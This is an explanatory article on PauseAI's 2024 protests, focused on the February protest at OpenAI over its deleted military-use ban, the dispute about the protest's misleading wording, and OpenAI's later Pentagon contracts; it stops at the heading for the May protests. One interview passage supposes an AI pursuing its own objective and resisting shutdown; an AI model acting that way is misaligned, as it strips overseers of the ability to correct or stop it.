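# PauseAI's 2024 protests: OpenAI's San Francisco office in February and the coordinated protests of 13 May

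## PauseAI and the change in OpenAI's policy on military use

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. On 12 February 2024 the group protested with another group, No AGI, outside the San Francisco office of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 13 May it held protests in thirteen countries, a week before governments met at the AI Seoul Summit. OpenAI had triggered the February protest a month earlier by removing a ban on "military and warfare" uses from the rules for its customers.

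The "AGI" in No AGI's name stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. OpenAI defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No AGI opposed building such systems at all. PauseAI's demand concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or beyond the most capable level of their time, and would not apply to smaller ones.

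### From an open letter to a street campaign

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and the labs carried on training.

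PauseAI took up the letter's request but addressed it to governments instead of companies. In a press release for a protest in Brussels on 23 May 2023, PauseAI (2023) cited the letter and argued that companies would not pause voluntarily because they were racing each other and none would give up its competitive position unprompted, so governments had to impose the pause. Because every country also has reasons not to go first, PauseAI asked for an international summit. Meindertsma made the same case to Euronews in *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023): "We can't just ask nicely for companies to stop their AI development".

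The group also dropped the six-month limit. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), Meindertsma said that PauseAI wanted a pause on the largest models until AI was "provably safe". He meant a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour, such as pursuing its own objective and resisting being shut down, or helping somebody make a biological weapon.

The host, Spencer Greenberg, pressed him on this. An AI that can find security flaws in software can help people repair the software or attack it, and Greenberg could not see how anyone would prove that it will only ever help with repairs. Meindertsma largely conceded the point. He did not know how to build a provably safe system or exactly how to define one, and was not convinced that anyone could. He argued that a pause is reversible and superhuman AI is not, so it is worth accepting some vagueness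 about when to resume. That is a reasonable argument for stopping, but if nobody can build a provably safe system, a pause on these terms never ends, which in practice comes close to No AGI's position.

Meindertsma's reasons for choosing protest over lobbying or research were partly personal. He told Clearer Thinking that he had read about AI safety for about seven years but saw it as an interesting abstraction and somebody else's problem. Around the launch of GPT-4 he came to believe that the danger could arrive in his own lifetime, and for about two months he cried every few days. He took a break from running his software company. In June 2023 he told Khatsenkova that there was "a real chance" of someone inventing a superintelligent machine within a couple of months, which did not happen.

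Meindertsma also thought that protests work by attracting press coverage, which people share on social media until a subject that few had thought about becomes one that people discuss. In his experience, people who hear about extinction risk often respond with denial, partly because they see nothing they could do about it. He thought they might believe the bad news more readily if they were also offered something to do, such as protesting.

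When Khatsenkova wrote about PauseAI, it had nearly 300 members and was lobbying the European Union. By the time of the podcast interview, its online chat server had about 800 members, and Meindertsma described protests as a small part of the group's work, which also included writing to politicians and making videos.

### The protests of 2023

On a web page from early 2024, PauseAI listed fourteen past protests, two of them marked as not officially its own. Six took place in London. The earliest entries are a protest at Google DeepMind in London on 19–22 May 2023 and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May, nine months before the February 2024 protest there.

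The Brussels protest followed on 23 May, outside a Microsoft office where Altman was due to speak. PauseAI chose the office because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Seven people came. Meindertsma calls this "our very first protest", which does not fit the dates on the group's own list. Perhaps he meant the first he attended.

On 21 October, in its most ambitious action of the year, PauseAI announced simultaneous protests at seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. On 1 November it protested at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government was hosting the first AI Safety Summit. PauseAI had been asking for a summit since May. The summit did not produce a pause, but its declaration acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI, and Meindertsma regarded the summit as a small first step.

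These events were all small. Meindertsma told the Clearer Thinking podcast that the largest had drawn "maybe 20 people". The episode appeared on 25 April 2024, but he described the Future of Life Institute's letter as about nine months old, so the interview was probably recorded around the turn of the year. If so, his figure covers the October protests and the one at Bletchley Park, but not the one in February. Many of the protesters were software and AI engineers, which he wanted to change.

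The press was losing interest too. A journalist had talked with the seven protesters in Brussels for half an hour and written what Meindertsma considered a fair article. Reporters covered the other early protests as well, but some later ones got almost no coverage, and he worried that the story of pausing AI would become boring. Because PauseAI relied on journalists to spread its message, it needed new occasions to protest. It also needed suitable places, and Meindertsma said that the group looked for locations that made sense "from a narrative perspective". OpenAI's change to its policy on military use in January 2024 gave the group a reason to protest, with the company's office as the obvious location.

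### The edit of 10 January 2024

OpenAI publishes its usage policies, the rules for what customers may do with its models, on a public web page that it rewrote on 10 January 2024. The changelog entry, still online in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), describes the rewrite as an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the military.

Two days later, on 12 January, a news site reported what had gone. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* compared the two versions:

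| | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | "military and warfare" | No mention |

OpenAI's old policy prohibited military use as a whole, so it formally barred an army from using ChatGPT even for paperwork. The new policy instead prohibited certain effects, whoever the customer was, so an army would break it only if its work harmed people or involved weapons. The rule on weapons became slightly wider, since it now covered using them as well as developing them.

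OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that are easy to remember, because ordinary people around the world now used its tools and could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix gave "Don't harm others" as one such principle and cited weapons and injury to others as clear examples. The bans on developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaching the security of computer systems also applied to the military, Felix said. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

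Felix later wrote in an email that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain "national security use cases that align with our ...", which explains the deletion of "military and warfare" better than readability does. Readability may well have been a motive for the rewrite as a whole, which changed much else, but the deleted phrase is not hard to read.

The experts The Intercept consulted thought OpenAI had loosened its policy. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on such risks, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to legality. Much military activity is lawful, so a rule based on legality permits much of it. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies the anthropology of technology, pointed to the difference between "military" and "weapons". A company could support command and control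 systems, which direct the use of weapons, and still maintain that it had nothing to do with weapons.

Some facts in the same article make the change look smaller. Nothing OpenAI then offered could plausibly kill anyone directly, though it could help an organisation that does kill people with code or procurement orders. US military staff already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork while the ban was in force. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. OpenAI removed a clear written prohibition in January, but it is hard to know how much that prohibition had ever restrained anyone.

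### What OpenAI disclosed about its Pentagon work

The change of wording became a bigger story once OpenAI confirmed that it was already working with the US Department of Defense. It did so on 14 January, shortly before the World Economic Forum in Davos, where news reports tend to place the confirmation. In a statement added that day to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was "already working with DARPA". The work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concerned tools for securing open-source software, on which much critical infrastructure depends. The spokesperson added that it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such projects, and that OpenAI had changed the policy to provide clarity "and the ability to have these discussions". The spokesperson also listed communications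 surveillance among the uses that were still forbidden.

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave the fuller account in an interview at Bloomberg's venue in Davos on Tuesday 16 January. Bloomberg published *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) the same day. Her remarks are sometimes dated 17 January because of later versions of the story. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024) is time-stamped early on the morning of the 17th, but it also places the interview on Tuesday.

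Makanju said the company had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which led many people to think it ruled out projects OpenAI considered worthwhile. One of the two she mentioned was the cybersecurity work, part of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also assisting with the competition.

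The other project concerned suicide among military veterans, and reports differ on how far it had gone. Stars and Stripes (2024), a newspaper for the US armed forces, wrote that OpenAI had "teamed up" with the Defense Department on the problem. Makanju was more tentative; she said, "We've been exploring whether it can assist". Bloomberg described initial talks with the US government. On this evidence, the veterans' project was still under discussion and only the DARPA project was under way.

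She also said the US government had not asked OpenAI to limit its cooperation with foreign militaries, although the company was focusing on American security agencies for now. Stars and Stripes quoted her as saying OpenAI had long believed that democracies "need to be in the lead" on AI.

OpenAI had announced in August 2023 that it would take part in the AI Cyber Challenge, as Stars and Stripes noted. For about five months, the company took part in a Pentagon competition while its public rules banned "military and warfare" uses. This supports OpenAI's claim that the old wording fit its work poorly. The company also began the work before it changed the rule, and it did not announce that it had removed the ban.

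### Usage policy, charter and contract

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had removed the ban from its "terms of service", but the ban was in its usage policies. This minor error matters because several documents govern what OpenAI and its customers may do, and the later argument over the February protest depended on which of them had changed.

OpenAI's usage policies bound customers through its *Business terms* (2023), the standard agreement for companies and developers at the time, which incorporated the policies by reference. OpenAI could suspend or cut off a customer who broke them repeatedly or seriously. The company writes the policies itself and can change them, as it did in January. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforce their policies.

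OpenAI published its charter in 2018 to set out its mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and the principles it would follow to achieve it. Unlike the usage policies, the charter covers the company's own conduct and sets no rules for customers. The 10 January edit changed the usage policies but not the charter.

A developer can also negotiate a contract with a particular customer that departs from its public rules. Klyman pointed out that a weapons manufacturer might obtain permissive terms from a developer whose published policy forbids weapons work. Regulators and the public might then assume that the published policy applied to every customer. Klyman presented this as a possibility and named no such deal.

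OpenAI has since made the practice explicit. The version of its usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 forbids national security uses without OpenAI's review and approval, and allows exceptions to some of its restrictions for specific partners, which may require written terms. No such arrangement was public in January 2024, so readers of the new page could see what OpenAI would accept from an ordinary customer, but not what terms, if any, it had agreed with the Pentagon.

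## The protest outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024

Organisers were already preparing the February protest when OpenAI's policy change gave it its theme. The main organiser was Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, a separate organisation from Meindertsma's international group. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and once worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. In The Inside View's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, recorded before the protest, she said that she had started working on AI only in April 2023, when polls showed strong public support for regulating it. She was still setting up PauseAI US in early 2024. Volunteers helped, but she handled the press alone.

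By her account, she planned a general protest against OpenAI about six weeks ahead, which means around the turn of the year. The Intercept did not report the deleted ban until 12 January. Mikhail Samin's *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) gives the same order of events, on the word of other people. Samin took part in the protest and wrote the post to attack its message, so he had no reason to help Elmore's case. (The "EA" of the title stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, in which Elmore had long been active.)

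Elmore divides a protest's demands into a "big ask" and a "small ask". The big ask is always to pause AI, and she expected most onlookers to learn only that. The small ask changes with each protest. It usually comes from the news and goes into the press release to give journalists a reason to cover the protest now. After the policy story broke, she made ending OpenAI's military work the small ask for 12 February. In the comments under Samin's post, she argued that even cybersecurity work was "a foot in the door" for closer military involvement later.

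Samin doubted that this was a small ask, because the announcement was mostly about the Pentagon. Elmore's description of the protest supports him. When the host of The Inside View asked her what it was about, she cited the change on military work and the Pentagon, and did not mention a pause.

She had chosen a company as the target partly to attract press coverage. Her first protest, outside Meta's San Francisco office in 2023, opposed the company's release of language models that anyone could download. It drew 25 people and more interest from journalists than she could easily handle. Her second, in a San Francisco park that October, was one of seven PauseAI protests ahead of the Bletchley Park summit, and it got less attention than she had hoped. She told The Inside View that she had "not cracked what makes the media interested". Her best guess was that people understand a protest more easily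 when it takes place outside a company's building and calls on that company to stop something. Many of the journalists who contacted her about Meta also already had things they wanted to say about the company.

### The argument on the event page

Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco* contains a copy of PauseAI's page for the event. The organisers wrote that OpenAI was trying to build an AI smarter than humans, and that hundreds of scientists were warning that this could end humanity. They gave these warnings as the reason over 33,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. This reads too much into the signatures, because the letter also raised worries about propaganda and lost jobs, so people could sign it without expecting extinction.

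The organisers also cited Altman's own statements. He had told TIME that OpenAI should slow down if its models were improving "in ways that we don't fully understand". In another interview, he had called predicting what models will be able to do a "fun guessing game" for OpenAI's employees. The organisers concluded that even OpenAI did not understand how its models improve, so by Altman's own standard it should slow down now.

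Taken literally, Altman's condition already held for every large language model, since nobody fully understands how these models acquire their abilities. Either OpenAI should have stopped long before, or Altman meant a looser standard, and the organisers did not consider which. The appeal to his condition is still their best argument, because OpenAI could not dismiss it as the opinion of outsiders.

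They turned to the Pentagon only after this, writing that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use without announcing it, and that TIME had reported a week later that the company would take the Pentagon as a client. They demanded that OpenAI end this relationship and accept no military clients. They argued that a company that could revise its ethical and safety boundaries "out of convenience" did not deserve trust.

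That last point connects the smaller demand to the larger one. If OpenAI will drop a rule that gets in the way of a contract, it may also drop a rule about dangerous models, which is a reason for governments to set the rules instead. The organisers did not say what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon, and in an earlier version they wrongly wrote that the company had changed its charter. A dispute over both points began right after the protest.

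The closing argument came from Kirchner, who called it "the Psychological Threat". The organisers wrote that many people value their work and find meaning in it, and so do not want an AGI to do it for them. This objection would apply even if AGI never killed anybody. The organisers overstated the point by misquoting OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most", not "all", economically valuable work.

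The page reads like two texts joined together, which fits Elmore's account of the planning. The first part would suit any protest against OpenAI and does not mention the military. The second opens with the Pentagon and then repeats the warning about the end of humanity. The Pentagon demand is the only specific one on the page, because the call to hit the brakes leaves open how long OpenAI should stop and whether governments should force it to.

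### PauseAI and No AGI

No AGI may have consisted of little more than Sam Kirchner. In a November 2025 statement that circulated with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US said Kirchner had used the name to run social media accounts and organise protests before Stop AI existed. PauseAI US also said it had been the primary organiser of the February protest. By the time of the statement, it had reason to play down the connection, since Elmore had expelled Kirchner for wanting to break the law at protests.

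On the evening of the protest, the two organisers described different goals to VentureBeat. Elmore wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Kirchner wanted people to understand "that we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place". He expected AGI to do "everything for everyone", which would remove the need for jobs in a society where people get much of their sense of meaning from work.

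The two positions were closer than this suggests. Elmore told The Inside View that she would stop campaigning if researchers solved safety, for instance if they could predict what a model was going to do from its internal numbers alone. But she thought it possible that nobody would ever find a way to make AI safe, and if a fifty-year pause brought no progress, the case for stopping permanently would seem clearer to her. When the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the positions in a debate about pausing AI, she asked him to put her under "stop", although she prefers the word "pause".

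Elmore and Kirchner disagreed mainly about what would follow if the safety problem were solvable. Elmore's campaign grounds for opposing AGI would no longer apply, but Kirchner would object as much as before, because an obedient and harmless AGI could still take over all the work. By printing his argument on the event page, PauseAI endorsed a reason for opposing AGI that its own condition for ending the pause does not address.

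Kirchner proposed "things like whole brain emulation" as an alternative, saying this "keeps human thought at the forefront of intelligence". In whole brain emulation, scientists would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record its nerve cells and the connections between them, then run a working model of that network as software. A sufficiently accurate copy should think and respond as that person would. Nobody was close to doing this with a human brain in 2024.

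Emulation would appeal to Kirchner because the most capable minds would still be human in origin, but it may not remove the psychological threat he describes. Software can run in many copies and often faster than the original, so emulated workers might take people's jobs just as an AGI would. An emulation that can do any intellectual task a human can would arguably count as AGI under the usual definition. VentureBeat printed the proposal without asking about these problems.

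### Outside the office

The protest ran from 16:30 to 18:00 on a Monday. Elmore chose the end of the working day to reach employees as they left. She told The Inside View that many of them had joined a company that, as she understood it, refused military work, and that if this was no longer their OpenAI they could leave or "agitate from within". She planned to use the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" tongue-in-cheek. Staff had posted it in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and nearly all of them threatened to quit unless he returned, which he did within days. If employees could overturn a board decision, they could presumably put pressure on Altman too.

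VentureBeat reported "dozens of protesters", who pleaded with engineers to stop working on advanced AI systems such as ChatGPT. It mentioned no arrests or blocked doors. The organisers had also announced a UK protest for the same day, but the event page never gave a location, and that protest may not have taken place.

No count more precise than "dozens" has been found. That would make the protest at least about as large as the 25-person one at Meta, and probably larger than the "maybe 20" that Meindertsma gave as PauseAI's largest turnout until then. Elmore was not worried about small turnouts. She told The Inside View that some people in the technology world find a poorly attended protest embarrassing and would rather not hold one, but that everything she had organised had started small and grown.

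The protest's small demand affected who came. According to Samin, three or four pro-Palestinian activists attended because they had seen the announcement and feared that military AI from OpenAI might help Israel. In the comments under his post, someone who had been to an earlier PauseAI protest said they stayed away from this one because they found its message misleading and saw little reason to believe that working with the military made human extinction more likely. These are only a handful of people, but they show that a topical demand can bring in newcomers who care about the topic and put off supporters who care only about the pause.

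Elmore argued for regulation, telling VentureBeat that "self governance is not enough for these companies". Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, she said, "then in November, they couldn't fire him". Her second example was that the company had since rewritten its usage policy and taken on military work. She asked what the point of such policies was if they did not stop OpenAI from doing whatever it wanted.

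The comparison with the board is the stronger of the two. The board dismissed Altman but could not make the dismissal last, so a check he had publicly described as important failed the first time anyone used it. The usage policy bound customers, not the company, so it was never a check on OpenAI. But the January edit shows that outsiders could not rely on the policy to stay the same, which is enough to support Elmore's conclusion that the rules should come from outside.

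She said she "would be so happy" to see the military relationship end, and called ending it "a really important boundary". VentureBeat published no response from OpenAI to anything the protesters said.

### The coverage

At least eight outlets covered the protest, more than the size of the crowd would suggest. VentureBeat interviewed both organisers and photographed them in front of the office. Much of the other coverage was rewritten from existing reports. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* credits VentureBeat and has a picture that, according to its German caption, shows a different event. Jobs & Hire's *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT, Swamped with Protesters* (2024) draws on the same interviews. CryptoRank's *Protesters Rally Against OpenAI’s Military Ties and AGI Development*, published on a site for cryptocurrency prices,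 opens almost exactly as VentureBeat does. The Decoder and CryptoRank both give the turnout as "dozens", but if they took the word from VentureBeat, they are not independent evidence for it.

PauseAI's *Press Materials & Media Coverage* lists further reports by Bloomberg, ReadWrite, Futurism and NewsBytes. Bloomberg's appeared in a newsletter the day after the protest. The headlines presented the event in quite different ways:

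| Outlet | Wording in the headline | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | "focuses on military work" | Military |
| ReadWrite | "Stop working with Pentagon" | Military |
| VentureBeat | "opposing military AI and AGI" | Military |
| CryptoRank | "OpenAI's Military Ties and AGI Development" | Military |
| Jobs & Hire | "Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT" | Military |
| The Decoder | "protest against AGI" | AGI |
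| NewsBytes | "calling for AI boycott" | AI in general |
| Futurism | "AI protesters swarm OpenAI HQ" | No demand |

Five of the eight headlines put the military first, and none presents a pause as the demand. Elmore had expected most onlookers to notice only the big ask, but anyone who saw just the headlines would more likely have learned of the small one. The small ask may well have drawn the press, but it did much less to spread the idea of a pause. Some of the verbs also suggest a bigger event than "dozens" does. Protesters "swarm" the office in Futurism's headline and "surround" it in NewsBytes's.

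Later coverage changed some details of VentureBeat's report. VentureBeat wrote that the organisers were responding "in part" to the policy change, which is accurate because they had planned the protest before the change. Jobs & Hire dropped "in part", making the change the only reason for the protest. The Decoder kept the qualification but attributed the call for outside regulation to both groups, although VentureBeat had quoted only Elmore on it. The Decoder also added that OpenAI was reportedly working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, which neither VentureBeat nor the organisers' event page had mentioned.

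## The dispute over the February protest's message

On 13 February, the day after the protest, Mikhail Samin published *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it he objected to the wording of the protest's announcement and press release. He wrote that they left out OpenAI's work for the Pentagon and implied that the usage policy had held the company back from military work. He also wrote that Elmore had kept the wording after he warned her about it on 31 January. He did not object to protesting at OpenAI, thought the event went mostly well, and had encouraged people to come even if they disliked its message.

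### What the announcement left out

The announcement invited people to tell OpenAI "Stop working with the Pentagon!" It did not mention that the known work consisted of the DARPA security project and the talks about veterans, or that the policy still banned weapons. Samin granted that the text was technically true but thought it would lead readers to imagine a different kind of work.

He had some evidence for this. The day after the protest, he talked to three participants who were surprised to hear what the work was, although all three would happily have come to a general protest against OpenAI's race to build AGI. One of his housemates lost interest in attending after a short conversation about the facts. He also suspected that the pro-Palestinian activists might have stayed away if they had known that OpenAI was not helping with weapons, but he did not report asking them. This is a small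 sample, though the whole crowd numbered only dozens.

Elmore replied in the comments that she had not expected readers to assume combat or weapons work. She blamed the "curse of knowledge", saying that she had thought about the issue for so long that she could no longer tell how it would look to a newcomer, and that her proofreaders knew it just as well. Elsewhere, she had mentioned OpenAI's remaining ban on weapons to ask how anyone could know that the next change would not lift it too. She also said that publicity material has little room for detail. Her message was that OpenAI should not cross the boundary at all, and she thought it would confuse people to add that this particular contract might be harmless.

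A commenter named Jason found the announcement's wording significantly misleading. The sentence about the Pentagon as a client directly follows the one about the deleted ban on "military and warfare" and begins with "Then", so it reads as an example of what OpenAI had just permitted. Jason wrote that someone new to the subject who later learned the facts would be unlikely to listen to the organisation behind the protest again.

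Lack of space is a weak defence, since "for cybersecurity" takes two words. Elmore's argument also needed those words, because she feared that harmless work would lead to harmful work, and readers can't follow that reasoning unless they know the present work is harmless. A useful check for a draft, proposed in another comment in the thread, is whether an opponent could answer it with one true sentence that would leave reasonable readers feeling misled. OpenAI could have done so by replying that it was helping to secure open-source software.

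### The "charter" error and the usage policy

Early versions of the announcement contained a plainer mistake, accusing OpenAI of changing its charter when it had changed its usage policy. Elmore said she had quoted the charter while drafting the press release and had then started calling both documents the "charter", in conversation as well as in writing. She had half convinced herself that OpenAI had broken its guiding principles. When she noticed the mistake, she corrected the wording, added a note admitting the error and spent hours looking for places where she or others had repeated it. She also told the protesters that changing the usage policy was much less serious. Samin accepted that this was an honest mistake and that she had corrected it.

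Samin objected that the corrected text still accused OpenAI of revising its "ethical and safety boundaries". He argued that the usage policy had never been such a boundary, because it covered OpenAI's publicly available services and did not prevent the company from signing a separate agreement with the Pentagon, even one to develop weapons.

A commenter involved in running LessWrong, another discussion site, argued similarly that terms of service are generally commitments users make to a company, which seldom promises anything in return. A site can forbid users to send too many automated requests and still make exceptions for search engines, as LessWrong has done, without breaking a promise. The commenter therefore thought it "kind of deceptive" to present the policy change as a broken commitment.

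Elmore largely conceded this. She had rushed to replace the wrong word without reconsidering the rest. With hindsight, she would have removed the language implying that OpenAI was being hypocritical. She did not think the correction affected the demand, because OpenAI was starting to work with the military regardless of which document it had changed, and she wanted it to stop.

Samin and the LessWrong commenter were right about who had to follow the policy. But the policy seems to have mattered more than Samin suggested, since OpenAI said in January that it had changed the wording partly to clear up doubts about projects like the DARPA one. It would have had little reason to do that if everyone involved thought the policy was irrelevant to its contracts.

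### The warning of 31 January

Samin quoted from the messages he had sent Elmore twelve days before the protest. He had told her that the phrase about taking the Pentagon as a client sounded to him like help "with offensives" and might mislead people who did not know the context. He suggested an accurate but still fairly alarming alternative, which was to write that OpenAI said it was working with DARPA on cybersecurity, that nobody knew whether it was also working on weapons, and that its governance structure would not stop it from doing so.

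Elmore said she had found Samin's criticisms confusing. She thought he was mainly arguing that the military work was acceptable because it was cybersecurity, which was not the point for her, and that he wanted more detail than the materials had room for. She was also busy with logistics. Samin had prefaced his remark by saying that perhaps he did not know English well, which may have made it easier to set aside. He had still identified the phrase and how it was likely to be misread, but the phrase stayed in.

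Whether the message was deceptive depends on what Elmore intended. A reader asked Samin to replace "deceptive" with "misleading", because people can mislead others by accident but "deception requires a deceiver". Samin first replied that he was accusing the whole community, which he said had known the truth and let a misleading message go out, regardless of any individual's intent. Another commenter doubted that anyone could separate "deceptive" from its usual meaning as an accusation against someone's character. Samin later edited the post to name Elmore and kept "deceptive" in the title.

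"Misleading" fits the evidence better. Elmore knew the facts and had received a warning, but she could plausibly have misjudged her readers, and nothing Samin published shows that Elmore wanted them to believe OpenAI was working on weapons.

### Military contracts as a cause for PauseAI

The LessWrong commenter also argued that a protest in PauseAI's name should not campaign on something mostly unrelated to pausing AI. This objection would apply even if the announcement were perfectly accurate. People who come to support a pause make the crowd larger, and the organisers can then present that crowd as evidence of opposition to military contracts, even though some of those people may have no view on them. Samin brought his own sign, with Elmore's approval, so onlookers could see what he thought, but he still counted towards the turnout.

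Elmore's "foot in the door" reply is an argument against military contracts, but it does little to connect them with a pause. OpenAI could give up the Pentagon as a client and still train more powerful models, which a pause would prevent whoever its customers were. The demand did illustrate how easily a company can rewrite its own rules, but almost any policy change could have illustrated that.

### OpenAI's military work after the protest

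Events have since tested Elmore's prediction that cybersecurity work would lead to closer military involvement, and Samin's argument that the usage policy did not determine what OpenAI could do for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon could get around the old ban through Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's technology, as experts told The Intercept when the policy changed. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that the Defense Department experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft confirmed that it offered this service to the US government that year under its own terms of service. If the report is accurate, the ban failed to keep the models from the Pentagon, which strongly supports Samin.

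In August 2024, six months after the protest, Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir partnered to offer AI services to US defence and intelligence agencies in classified settings, with OpenAI's GPT-4 at the centre of the partnership, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024).

On 16 June 2025, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract of its own, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes. OpenAI (2025) listed uses including improving health care for service members, analysing purchasing data and defending against cyberattacks. The Pentagon's announcement, reproduced by the contracts database HigherGov, also mentioned "warfighting". Breaking Defense (2025) reported an initial commitment of just under $2 million. In October, US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, signed a separate agreement with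 OpenAI for training on AI platforms. HigherGov lists the agreement at $3.5 million.

OpenAI said that every use under the $200 million contract had to comply with its usage policies. This complicates Samin's argument, because the public policy's wording matters if a contract can apply that policy to the Pentagon. Under the wording in force until January 2024, a contract for "warfighting" would have violated the policy. OpenAI could have negotiated an exception, but the edit made one unnecessary.

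The negotiations of early 2026 were about how much control OpenAI would keep. On 6 February it agreed to an expanded version of the contract, according to documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). One includes a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom refuses the Pentagon. OpenAI says that this document was an early draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation within hours, so it remains unclear which account is right.

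Three days later OpenAI announced that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon had asked that the technology be available for "all lawful uses". Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* explained that this meant the company could not impose its own restrictions on moral or technical grounds.

Anthropic refused similar terms for its model Claude because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). The agreement covered the use of OpenAI's models on classified systems.

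The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, permits use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract's weapons restriction is narrower than the red line, forbidding the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. For the rest, OpenAI relies on practical safeguards: it runs the models in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones, keeps control of the safety software and involves its own security-cleared staff.

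People inside and outside the company attacked the deal, and Altman conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published additional terms that forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the surveillance terms were a significant improvement but did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

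On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a military version of ChatGPT, to GenAI.mil, which by then had 1.7 million users (Fortune, 2026). Troops and civilian staff can use it for sensitive but unclassified work. In November NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help, and the company gave the alliance access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI (Tucker, 2026).

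### Elmore's prediction and Samin's argument in hindsight

Elmore was right that the involvement would grow. Two years after the protest, OpenAI had gone from helping with a security competition to supplying models for classified military systems. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) presented the GenAI.mil work as building on the company's collaboration with DARPA. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the prototypes of 2025 became the basis for the tools on classified networks.

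It is less clear that the DARPA work caused the rest. Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI received prototype contracts of the same size in 2025, and xAI was not among the companies reported to be helping with DARPA's competition. The Pentagon evidently wanted several suppliers. OpenAI would probably have become one of them even if it had met the protesters' demand in February 2024 and later changed its mind.

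The same events support Samin's claim that contracts matter more than the usage policy. The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic and OpenAI's revisions in March were both about contract terms. OpenAI also criticised other AI companies for relying primarily on usage policies as safeguards in national security work. But Samin's claim weakens his complaint that protesters should have known OpenAI's public policy still banned weapons. If a separate contract could override that policy, as he argued, protesters could infer little from the ban about what OpenAI might later agree to do for the Pentagon.

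## The protests of 13 May 2024

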